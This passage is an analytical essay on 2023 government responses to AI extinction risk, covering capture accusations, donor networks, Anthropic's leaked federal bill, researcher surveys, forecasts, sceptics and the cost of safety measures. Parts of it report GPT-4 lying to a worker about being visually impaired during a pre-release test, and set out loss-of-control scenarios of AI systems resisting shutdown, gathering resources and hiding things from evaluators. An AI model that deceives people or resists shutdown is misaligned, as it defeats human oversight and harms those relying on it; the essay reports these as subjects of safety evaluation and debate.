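More recent behaviour is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Ma (2026) notes in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* that Amodei and Altman have both softened their warnings about job losses as their companies prepare to sell shares to the public. If alarm attracted investors, we would expect them to keep those warnings strong before a share sale. However, the warnings were about jobs rather than extinction, and a company that used alarm as advertising might also soften it after going too far.

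Another version of the argument is that extinction talk served to distract. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for the Berlin non-profit AlgorithmWatch, compares AI companies with tobacco companies. In December 1953, cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and agreed to keep saying that more research was needed, a defence that other industries later copied. Kayser-Bril thinks AI executives found a new method, which was to draw attention to enormous future dangers so that discrimination and deepfakes would look small and only they would seem able to handle the technology. He points out that executives who signed the pause letter, such as Musk, didn't pause.

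He doesn't claim there was a secret meeting, and thinks it more likely that executives noticed the story worked and kept telling it. His best example is Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, who repeated the extinction statement in a September 2023 speech and moments later praised the voluntary rules American companies had accepted.

The available evidence doesn't support the comparison with tobacco companies. They denied a danger that their own scientists had confirmed, and lawyers eventually found the documents. The equivalent for AI would be internal papers showing that executives thought extinction was nonsense, but the emails released so far show the opposite. Kayser-Bril also overstates the change in government thinking by writing that older government documents, such as American ones from 2016, never listed societal collapse among the risks of AI. The Obama White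 House's 2016 report on AI described a scenario in which superintelligent machines left humans extinct, although it concluded that such worries should have little effect on policy at the time.

Present harms also didn't get less regulation in the short run, though they should have if the focus on extinction had distracted governments. Three months after von der Leyen's speech, negotiators agreed on an AI Act that covered hiring, credit and policing as well as general-purpose models. The Commission later proposed delaying many of those rules, but not until November 2025, when officials were paying much less attention to extinction. The distraction argument fits the Bletchley summit, which had a narrow agenda, better than it fits Biden's order.

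### Advocates inside government

Donors had a more direct route than companies, because they paid the salaries of people who worked on policy. In October 2023, Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The foundation, since renamed Coefficient Giving, mainly spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money and ranks AI catastrophe among its top concerns.

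Many of the fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Politico's later *DC vs. Silicon Valley* found staff funded by Open Philanthropy in all three Senate offices that Schumer had asked to help him look into AI. More than half a dozen sceptical researchers told Politico that this network was skewing how policymakers discussed AI safety.

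The clearest evidence of influence is in Biden's executive order. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND, a research organisation that has advised the Pentagon since the 1940s, had helped draft the order, and that the order's reporting requirements for the most powerful models closely matched RAND's recommendations. Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity, and RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had worked in the Biden White House until 2022. The reporting requirements were most of what the order did about frontier models, so that part might have looked quite different without RAND and its funders.

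Britain had a similar overlap of people. Ian Hogarth, whom Sunak chose to lead the Foundation Model Taskforce, was an investor who had published a long essay two months earlier about slowing the race to "God-like AI". He had invested in Anthropic and other companies, and agreed to sell his holdings in those that built foundation models.

This kind of influence is common and legal. Environmental charities and arms manufacturers also pay for experts who end up advising officials. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia helped pay for six AI fellows whom the American Association for the Advancement of Science placed in Congress in 2023. According to The New American, a conservative magazine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said that Horizon was a separate organisation and denied that the foundation had a say in choosing, training or placing Horizon's fellows.

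Officials may also have sought out people who shared a concern they already had. Matheny told RAND's staff that the National Security Council and two government departments were deeply concerned about catastrophic risks from future AI and had asked RAND for analyses. His account is convenient for RAND but plausible, because security officials spend their careers on rare disasters. The funded network would be a poor explanation for this concern if officials with no connection to it had reached the same view, but there is too little evidence from 2023 to tell whether any had. The network also can't explain much of what Congress did, since Congress passed no law on frontier models in 2023 or 2024.

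Some critics treat the donors as a front for the companies, and the two do have financial ties. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that a licensing system "concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further", because only a few firms could cope with one. She argued that those firms belonged to Open Philanthropy's network.

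SB 1047 is hard to reconcile with the idea that the donors were working for OpenAI, the biggest company in their network. OpenAI lobbied against the bill, while one of the bill's sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy had supported with millions of dollars. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, did have a possible financial interest in the bill. He had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems and might have gained customers from the bill's auditing rules. He gave up his stake in July 2024 after critics raised the issue.

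### Sacks and the leaked Anthropic bill

In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, revived the capture charge, this time against Anthropic instead of OpenAI. He accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a rush of state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. Amodei replied a week later that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had endorsed, exempted businesses with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its main requirements. He added that Anthropic had no reason to harm start-ups because they were among its most important customers.

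His reply holds for start-ups but doesn't address larger rivals. SB 53 requires big developers to publish safety frameworks, which Anthropic was already doing. A company gains from a law that makes its competitors do what it already does, even when those competitors are large. The gain is probably slight, because most of the other leading laboratories had also published frameworks, and writing one costs very little compared with training a model.

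Anthropic has also spent heavily in support of regulation, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safety rules. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) contrasts this with Leading the Future, a political committee that planned to spend $125 million that year to elect supporters of lighter regulation. The committee's backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The industry is therefore funding both sides, but the side that wants fewer rules has much more money.

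In August Amodei again answered the charge of capture. Ma reports that he said Anthropic had favoured policies that slow frontier companies and help smaller rivals. He thinks AI concentrates power regardless of regulation, because models improve with the resources spent on them. He also supported a body modelled on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers. Brokers fund FINRA themselves, which makes it an awkward example for someone rejecting that charge.

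In June Anthropic asked Congress not to block state AI laws without a "rigorous" federal one, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald. On 16 October Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft of a federal bill, which the company had been showing to congressional offices. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) sets out the bill's terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. The bill would also have overridden state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports.

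Safety advocates were furious. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in July. Both bills would require outside evaluators, but Anthropic's would let evaluators certify themselves and let the companies they examined pay them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, expected evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. When deciding whether to block a model, the court would have to weigh the harm to its developer, but the draft did not tell it to weigh the harm of leaving the model on the market. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode concluded that the draft might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is under existing law.

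Hashim preferred parts of the draft to the FRONTIER Act, including its rules on company security and on AI systems that do AI research, but he thought it read like business interests winning out over safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected that a draft shown to Congress signals what its author would settle for. He quotes the reply of Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who said congressional offices had wanted to see the company's ideas as a bill and that the text left out some things Anthropic would like to become law. Cimino also called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

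The draft is good evidence that Anthropic was acting in its own interest, but poor evidence for what Sacks alleged. A company trying to shut out rivals would want expensive licences and demanding inspectors. Anthropic's bill would have kept inspections cheap and rarely let the government intervene, which would have suited OpenAI, Google and xAI just as well. The bill resembles what OpenAI sought in Brussels in 2022 much more than what Altman requested in the Senate in 2023. Its strongest opponents came from the safety movement, which critics describe as a front for the companies.

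Amodei had already asked Congress, in a public letter, for rules on all frontier companies. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) reported on 1 December that his proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Six days later, Amodei conceded that the company had made mistakes with the draft. In remarks reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), he said that his team had gone further than it was supposed to and that he had not read the text himself.

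## What the evidence available in 2023 supported

The motives of companies and donors cannot show whether the danger was real. By the end of 2023, officials had good evidence that AI was improving quickly and that many researchers took the possibility of extinction seriously, but they had no reliable way to estimate how likely it was. The best models were still easy to control, and forecasters with strong records put the danger much lower than AI experts did. This evidence justified spending money to learn more, but not a policy that depended on a particular probability.

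### The argument for loss of control

Swoboda and colleagues set out the usual argument. People struggle to say exactly what they want, like King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. An AI system may therefore end up with a goal its makers did not intend. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on, gathers resources and keeps its goal unchanged, an idea researchers call instrumental convergence. If the system could also improve its own design, each improvement might speed up the next until it was far more capable than people. Anyone who then tried to switch it off would face a system that could plan better than they could.

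AI researchers had doubts about several of these steps. In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed them for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median respondent thought the claim that AI doing its own research would make technology advance ten times faster within five years was about as likely to be right as wrong. Respondents also judged how likely some leading systems were to have each of eleven traits by 2043. Taking actions to gain power was the only trait to which the median respondent gave less than even odds. That is somewhat reassuring, but a chance below even can still be high for something so dangerous.

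The argument doesn't depend on sudden self-improvement. *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper for the Bletchley summit, described a slower route to losing control. People might hand over more and more decisions to AI because it was cheaper or better at making them, until taking them back cost too much. As with climate change, many people could see this happening and still fail to stop it. The paper added that a system could actively take control only if it had both the disposition to do so and the ability to overcome countermeasures. Researchers can look for evidence of each separately, and in 2023 they had much more evidence about ability than about disposition.

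### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 less than three years later. On a widely used multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, where guessing scores 25%, GPT-3 scored about 44%, GPT-3.5 scored 70% and GPT-4 scored 86%. By outside estimates, OpenAI used about sixty times as much training compute for GPT-4 as for GPT-3.

The jump continued a long trend. According to the UK government's discussion paper, the compute used to train leading systems had grown by a factor of 55 million in a decade, doubling about every five months. Each year, better algorithms had also roughly halved the compute needed for a given result. The officials expected rapid progress to last for several more years, because it came from several sources and a problem with one was unlikely to stop it. But they thought compute growth would be hard to sustain past 2030, when a single training run could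 cost hundreds of billions of pounds.

Forecasters had underestimated how quickly AI would improve. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on a set of competition mathematics problems by the middle of 2022. The forecasters expected the best system to solve about 13% of them, and it solved 50%. After that result, officials would have been unwise to assume that dangerous abilities were decades away. But getting better at mathematics does not by itself make a model more inclined to resist its users, so the trend supported only part of the argument that people could lose control of AI.

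### Early tests for dangerous capabilities

Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center, a Californian non-profit, test early versions for the ability to copy themselves and acquire resources. The testers found the model ineffective at this. In one widely retold exercise, the model needed a worker to solve an online puzzle designed to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have a vision impairment. A researcher had helped it through the task, so the episode showed that GPT-4 could produce a useful lie, but not that it was pursuing a plan of its own.

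In a later study, the same group tested AI agents (models connected to software that lets them take a series of actions) on twelve tasks related to surviving and spreading without human help. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. Ministers and experts at Bletchley similarly found existing systems relatively easy to control because the systems needed human prompting and generally failed at planning over time, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries, 1 November* (2023).

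The evidence on biological weapons was more worrying but hard to interpret. In a 2023 classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students without scientific training used chatbots for an hour. The chatbots suggested four pathogens that might cause a pandemic and described how to make them from synthetic DNA. But the students might have found the same information with a search engine. According to the British discussion paper, studies had not yet controlled for this, and significant barriers to novel laboratory work remained.

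None of these tests found a model that could cause a catastrophe on its own, but they did find weak versions of several relevant abilities. Because the systems were also improving quickly, there was good reason to repeat the tests on every new generation.

### The British government's assessment

Civil servants addressed extinction most directly in the Government Office for Science's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023). After consulting more than 50 experts, they concluded that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future frontier models. They also reported that many experts thought the risk very unlikely and saw few plausible ways it could happen. An AI system would have to gain control over something like weapons or financial systems, then use it harmfully while defeating every attempt to stop it.

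"Cannot rule it out" is an easy standard to meet, since officials could say the same of many dangers they sensibly ignore. But it honestly described what they knew, and they didn't treat it as proof. They warned that many people predicting human-level AI soon had a commercial interest in the prediction, and that neglecting clear near-term risks for the sake of unpredictable later ones would be inefficient. Their five scenarios for 2030 ranged from disappointing progress to a system so capable that evaluators could not tell whether it was hiding something.

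Sunak's caveats at the Royal Society matched what his own civil servants had found, which counts against the idea that he inflated the evidence. The evidence may still have been slanted when it reached him, because *Frontier AI* openly states that it focused on evidence for risks. But its reviewers included Arvind Narayanan, a well-known sceptic, as well as Yoshua Bengio.

### Surveys of AI researchers

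For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The respondents put the chance that superintelligence would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity at about one in three. "Bad" can mean much less than extinction, so that figure gives little information about the risk of extinction.

Later surveys were more specific. They asked researchers to assume that AI would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues put this question to authors from two leading machine-learning conferences, as reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). AI Impacts repeated it in 2022 (*2022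 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022), and the 2023 survey extended it to six publication venues.

| Year of survey | Answers (response rate) | Median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome | Mean | Even chance of human-level AI by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 (21%) | 5% | 9% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 (17%) | 5% | 14% | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | 5% | 9% | 2047 |

The medians don't show how widely respondents disagreed. In 2022, a quarter of them gave the worst outcome a 0% chance, while almost half gave it a chance of 10% or more.

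Low response rates are a worry because people who fear AI may be keener to answer. The organizers tried to prevent this by keeping the topic vague in their invitations, and in 2023 they offered $50 for taking part. The possible bias is also limited. In 2023, about 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Even if every researcher who ignored the invitation would have answered zero, that would still be about one in twelve of everyone the survey reached. This is a small minority, but a large one among people developing the technology themselves.

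More seriously, the answers were inconsistent. In 2022 AI Impacts asked some respondents for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the median answer was 5%. It asked others for the probability that people's inability to control AI would cause the same outcome, and the median was 10%. The second probability can't be higher, because losing control is one of the ways AI could cause that outcome. Only about 150 people answered each question, so the gap could have been chance. But the same gap appeared in 2023 with 1,321 and 661 answers, so the wording probably caused it, since describing how a disaster happens can make it seem more likely.

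### Whether the estimates moved after ChatGPT

Experts' risk estimates did not rise between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included ChatGPT, GPT-4 and both open letters. The median stayed at 5%, the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the medians for the two questions about extinction or disempowerment did not change. Panic among experts should have pushed these estimates up. Researchers did change their minds about timing. They expected human-level AI 13 years earlier than they had in 2022, after moving the date by only one year between 2016 and 2022.

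This is fairly strong evidence against an availability cascade among AI researchers. The new models led them to expect faster progress, which was reasonable, but did not make them more afraid. It also counts against the view that ChatGPT revealed a danger experts had missed, since their median estimate had been the same since 2016. If anyone recognized the danger late, it was governments.

A stable median isn't necessarily accurate. Someone who expects human-level AI 13 years sooner should probably worry more, because there is less time to make it safe. The median stayed at 5% anyway, which suggests that many people were using 5% as a round number for "unlikely but possible". Grace and colleagues published the new results in January 2024, so officials couldn't have read them in 2023, but the 2016 and 2022 surveys were already public.

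The researchers' other answers were a better guide to policy. In 2023, 70% wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority than it had. About 35% preferred slower progress over the next five years, while 38% preferred faster. More than half thought other people's concerns about AI were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstanding the research. So researchers broadly supported the kind of work Britain's safety institute would do, but there was no majority for a pause.

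### The forecasting tournament

Knowing how AI works doesn't make someone good at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, tried to combine both skills in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 80 experts on various dangers and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. Participants made predictions alone, then discussed them in teams, and could earn money for persuasive arguments as well as for accuracy.

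The institute published the results in the summer of 2023. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. The median AI expert put it at 3%, about eight times as high. For a catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity, the estimates were 2.1% and 12%, a ratio of about six. By the break-even rule, a cheap measure could be worthwhile on either group's extinction estimate, but a £10 billion measure that removed 1% of the risk would be worthwhile only on the experts'.

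Months of argument between superforecasters and experts changed few minds. One reason is that the question concerned 2100, which was 78 years away, so they couldn't wait to see who was right, as forecasters usually can. Another is that neither group could show that its kind of expertise was the right one. Superforecasters had learned that dramatic change is usually less likely than it sounds, but experts thought this habit would mislead people about a technology without precedent.

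There are reasons to discount both numbers. Superforecasters earned their reputations mostly on questions about the next year or two. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the experts were not a random sample. Estimates of small probabilities also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a related study that Grace and colleagues describe, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on the wording. The graduates gave much lower numbers after seeing the odds of other rare events.

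### The sceptics' case

Yann LeCun thought the argument for loss of control didn't explain why a machine would seek power. He believed that people seek power because they evolved as social animals, and that a machine would have no such drive unless its designers put one there. In June 2023 he told the BBC that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous". He compared demands to make superhuman AI safe to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had built one.

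Believers in instrumental convergence reply that power can be useful to a machine that doesn't enjoy it. LeCun answered that engineers would build in limits and correct faults as they went along. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) reconstructs a fuller version of his argument from a podcast interview he gave in early 2024. He expected people's own AI assistants to block manipulation by other systems, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also expected new discoveries to spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage. Correcting faults along the way has improved safety in many industries, but it depends on early failures being small enough to survive.

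LeCun also doubted that language models would lead to human-level intelligence at all. These models write one token at a time, so he argued that small errors accumulate. If each token has a chance *e* of taking the answer off course, the probability that an answer of *n* tokens stays correct is

(1 − e)^n

If each token has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of being entirely correct, and one of 5,000 tokens has less than a 1% chance. This matched what people saw in 2023, when agents often got stuck in loops or failed at a crucial step. But the calculation assumes that errors are independent, and it no longer applies if a model can notice and correct them.

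In 2015, Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's deep-learning research team, compared fear of hostile AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) catalogue such arguments, which they reject, in *AI Risk Skepticism*. They report Ng's view that the future is too uncertain for this kind of worry to be useful. They also repeat a well-known reply that companies are already spending heavily on more capable AI, so the situation is more like planning to move everyone to Mars without considering what they will breathe.

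Ng's argument in 2023 was harder to answer. After the extinction statement came out, he wrote that AI would help protect humanity from pandemics, climate change and asteroids, so anyone who wanted people to survive should want it sooner. Slowing AI down could lead to more deaths. But his conclusion holds only if AI reduces those dangers by more than it adds, and judging that requires comparing probabilities that he considered too uncertain to estimate.

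Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, questioned how much GPT-4's test scores meant. In March 2023 they gave GPT-4 easy programming problems from a contest website. It could regularly solve those published before 5 September 2021, but none of those published after 12 September. Its training data ended around then, so it had probably memorised the older ones. They also thought exams were a poor guide to professional work, because practising law involves different tasks from answering bar exam questions.

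They were equally doubtful about probabilities of extinction. As they explained in full in July 2024, an insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and an astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from physics. Extinction by AI has no past cases and no accepted theory, so any estimate is a personal judgment that looks more precise than it is. The inconsistent survey answers support them. Their argument is a strong objection to using a 5% estimate to justify an expensive policy, and an equally strong objection to claiming to know that the probability is close to zero.

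Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had led Google's work on AI ethics together, had a different complaint. In 2021 they, Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major called language models "stochastic parrots", which combine words according to probability without reference to meaning. The four argued in March 2023 that the pause letter drew attention to imaginary minds and away from the companies building these systems. They wanted firms to disclose their training data and answer for harms such as worker exploitation, stolen text and fake media.

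The claim about meaning may have less bearing on danger than it seems. The Government Office for Science noted that the difference between real reasoning and pattern matching matters less if the resulting ability carries over to other tasks. As for the complaint about attention, Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that talk of extinction had caused the boom in AI investment, and thought it simpler to suppose that ChatGPT had caused both. Gebru's point that firms should answer for present harms holds whatever the chance of extinction.

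### Why experts disagree

Later research suggests that more facts about existing models would not have settled the argument. Koçak and colleagues used language models to extract the reasoning from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast, and compared optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about extinction. The two sides disagreed about what would happen next and what would cause it, but rarely about how things stood at the time. LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible, both regarded extinction as unacceptable, but they disagreed about how fast AI would improve and whether people could recover from a failure. The podcast's guests are not a representative group, but an earlier project that brought opposing experts together for months also produced little agreement.

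In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) examined what experts knew, emailing 1,090 people and receiving 111 replies. Respondents tended to see AI either as a tool people can control or as something that may become an agent they cannot. The least worried were also the least familiar with safety research, and 63% of all respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence. Some sceptics may therefore have been rejecting an argument they had never properly read. But people who find a field implausible also have little reason to learn its vocabulary, and the most worried respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. Still, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

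### Failure of imagination

People who defend acting early on AI sometimes appeal to the attacks of 11 September 2001. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks for the US government, concluded that "the most important failure was one of imagination". Officials had worried about aircraft being used as weapons before the 1996 Atlanta Olympics, and a man arrested in the Philippines in 1995 had talked of crashing a plane into the CIA's headquarters. The commissioners' criticism was that nobody had properly done the routine work of preparing for an attack with hijacked aircraft. Intelligence analysts had known since Pearl Harbor how to prepare for surprise attacks: imagine how one might happen, decide which signs would give it away, look for those signs and plan a defence.

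In that sense the comparison with AI is quite good. The American and British governments had both mentioned existential risk in earlier reports, but neither was then testing models for signs of it, as safety institutes later began to do. The comparison is weaker as evidence about the danger itself. Al-Qaeda had bombed two American embassies in 1998 and a warship in 2000, so analysts in 2001 were dealing with an enemy that had already killed hundreds of people.

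It also has a built-in bias, because governments set up commissions after disasters, not after false alarms. Suppose officials receive 1,000 warnings, of which ten are true, and credible experts support eight of the true warnings and 99 of the false ones. A commission that studied the ten disasters would find that officials had ignored credible experts in eight of them, which would make the officials look negligent. But an official who acted on every credible warning would have acted 107 times and been right eight times. That might still be sensible if acting took little effort and did little harm.

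Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the Bletchley summit, described one such false alarm in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. For years, governments warned of a "Cyber 9/11", a single catastrophic attack over the internet. Martin thought the warnings were sincere but wrong, and that the effort governments put into this threat left them less able to deal with flawed software, which criminals and hostile states exploited every day. He thought even the wildest optimist would accept some monitoring of existential risk from AI, but he worried about how much of governments' limited attention it would take.

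## What the measures cost and what they achieved

The 2023 measures were cheap. Britain spent roughly £200 million on them up to March 2026, and the United States spent far less on its own institute. Governments gained the ability to test frontier models, and some companies fixed faults that government testers found. It is much harder to say whether the measures slowed innovation, drew attention away from present harms or made extinction less likely, because nobody can observe what would have happened if governments had done nothing.

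### Public money

The Bletchley Park summit cost the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) £27.7 million, according to DSIT's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request. DSIT also runs the British safety institute, which grew out of the taskforce that Sunak launched with £100 million. DSIT (2025) budgeted £66 million for the institute in 2025–26 and £60 million a year from then until 2030, to "maintain current operations". The summit, the initial £100 million and the 2025–26 budget add up to about £194 million, a little under £3 for each person in Britain. This total is rough because the £100 million is the amount announced, which may differ from the amount spent.

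These are small sums for a science ministry. DSIT gives more than twice as much each year to the National Measurement System, which maintains Britain's standards for weight, length and time. The UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* sets out £1.6 billion over four years for AI from the main public research funder, almost seven times what the institute will get in the same period.

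The American institute had much less. Congress gave it up to $10 million for the 2024 fiscal year, according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First of Its Kind Funding*. A letter published by the Federation of American Scientists (2024) urged Congress to add the $47.7 million that NIST, the institute's parent agency, had requested for AI research, standards and testing.

By the break-even rule, Britain's £194 million was worth spending if it lowered the chance of extinction by about 1.4 in a million. If the risk was 0.38%, the median superforecaster's estimate, the summit and the institute had to cut that risk by about one part in 2,700. That is a small reduction, but nobody has shown that they achieved it. Work on fraud or ordinary hacking is valuable for other reasons but does little to reduce the risk of extinction.

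### Paperwork for AI companies

The best official estimate of the compliance burden comes from a rule that the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed in September 2024 to make Biden's reporting duty quarterly (Federal Register, 2024). Companies above the compute thresholds would have reported their plans for the next six months, then answered the bureau's questions within 30 days. The bureau expected this to take all companies together 5,000 hours a year, and thought that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds. With 15 companies, that is 333 hours each, or about two months of one person's work. At $200 an hour, it would have cost the whole industry $1 million a year.

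An agency proposing a rule has a reason to keep its cost estimate low, and this one covers paperwork rather than safety tests. But the order did not require companies to run any tests, and even ten times the estimate would be a tenth of the cost of one $100 million training run. Most of this expense never arose because Trump revoked the order before the quarterly reporting rule became final, though companies had to answer a compulsory survey that the bureau sent out on 26 January 2024.

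Writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, Hodan Omaar warned in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) that the rule could burden open-source projects and so hinder innovation. But the bureau had noted that its threshold was higher than "all or virtually all models in use", so hardly any open project would have had to report at the time. Omaar also objected that a compute threshold could miss high-performing models. This objection is stronger, but it conflicts with the first, because a threshold low enough to catch strong small models would cover many more open projects.

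### Investment and open models

Investment grew quickly throughout the period. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, according to Stanford University's annual AI Index, cited by Swoboda and colleagues. Most of that year came before Biden's order, so 2024 is a better test of its effect. The index later reported funding of $33.9 billion for 2024. In Britain, companies have promised £44 billion of AI investment since July 2024, to be spent over several years, according to DSIT's *Performance report* (2025).

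None of these figures isolates the effect of the measures. Funding was never going to rise eightfold every year, so the slower growth in 2024 can't simply be blamed on regulation. A proper comparison would need similar companies with and without the reporting duty. The few American companies near the threshold all had that duty, and the rest of the industry differed from them in almost every other way.

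Companies that wanted to avoid reporting might have stopped training just below 10^26 operations, but there is little sign that any did. Meta's largest model of 2024 was far below the threshold. xAI appears to have trained Grok 3 with several times the threshold amount, mostly while the order was still in force. Evidence from only two companies is weak, but these two were among the best placed to change their plans.

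Developers also kept releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download. Meta released that same large model nine months after Biden signed the order, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day Trump revoked it. In July 2024 Meta withheld some models from the EU and complained of unpredictable regulation, but it was objecting to privacy law that predated the 2023 turn. California's SB 1047 may have made some investors hesitate while it looked likely to pass. Nobody has measured that effect, and Newsom's veto meant no start-up had to comply with the bill.

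### Whether extinction talk crowded out present harms

Critics who say extinction risk crowds out other AI problems complain more often about attention than money. In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* asked people to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Price quotes this line to dispute it. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports that researchers on bias and discrimination think the extinction camp has been better organised, better at recruiting students and better at placing sympathetic people in influential jobs, and that regulators and funders therefore neglect harms already under way. The paper adds that the two camps overlap, since both doubt that technology companies take responsibility seriously and both support many of the same policies.

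Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of this complaint in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments on a total of 10,800 people and registered their hypotheses in advance. The first, on 1 February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, on 21 May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, on 13 June, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi recruited everyone through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and balanced the samples by gender and political ideology.

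Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short opening texts, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A fourth group, the control, read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ between groups.

In the first experiment, participants then rated how likely AI was to cause various harms or be capable of causing them. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed up likelihood and impact, so in the second they asked separately how likely each harm was within ten years and how significant it would be. In the third they used all three questions. The table shows how far the ratings of people who had read the existential headlines differed from those of the control group. An adjusted P value below 0.05 usually counts as evidence that a difference is more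 than chance, and the adjustment allows for the large number of hypotheses.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference from control | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
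| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm and, if anything, slightly more worried about immediate harm. The exception was the second experiment, where worry about immediate harm fell by 0.42 points, as the distraction theory predicts. That drop narrowly missed the usual cut-off for statistical significance and did not reappear in the larger third experiment. The third experiment's figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a true drop of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely. In every group of that experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to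 do so.

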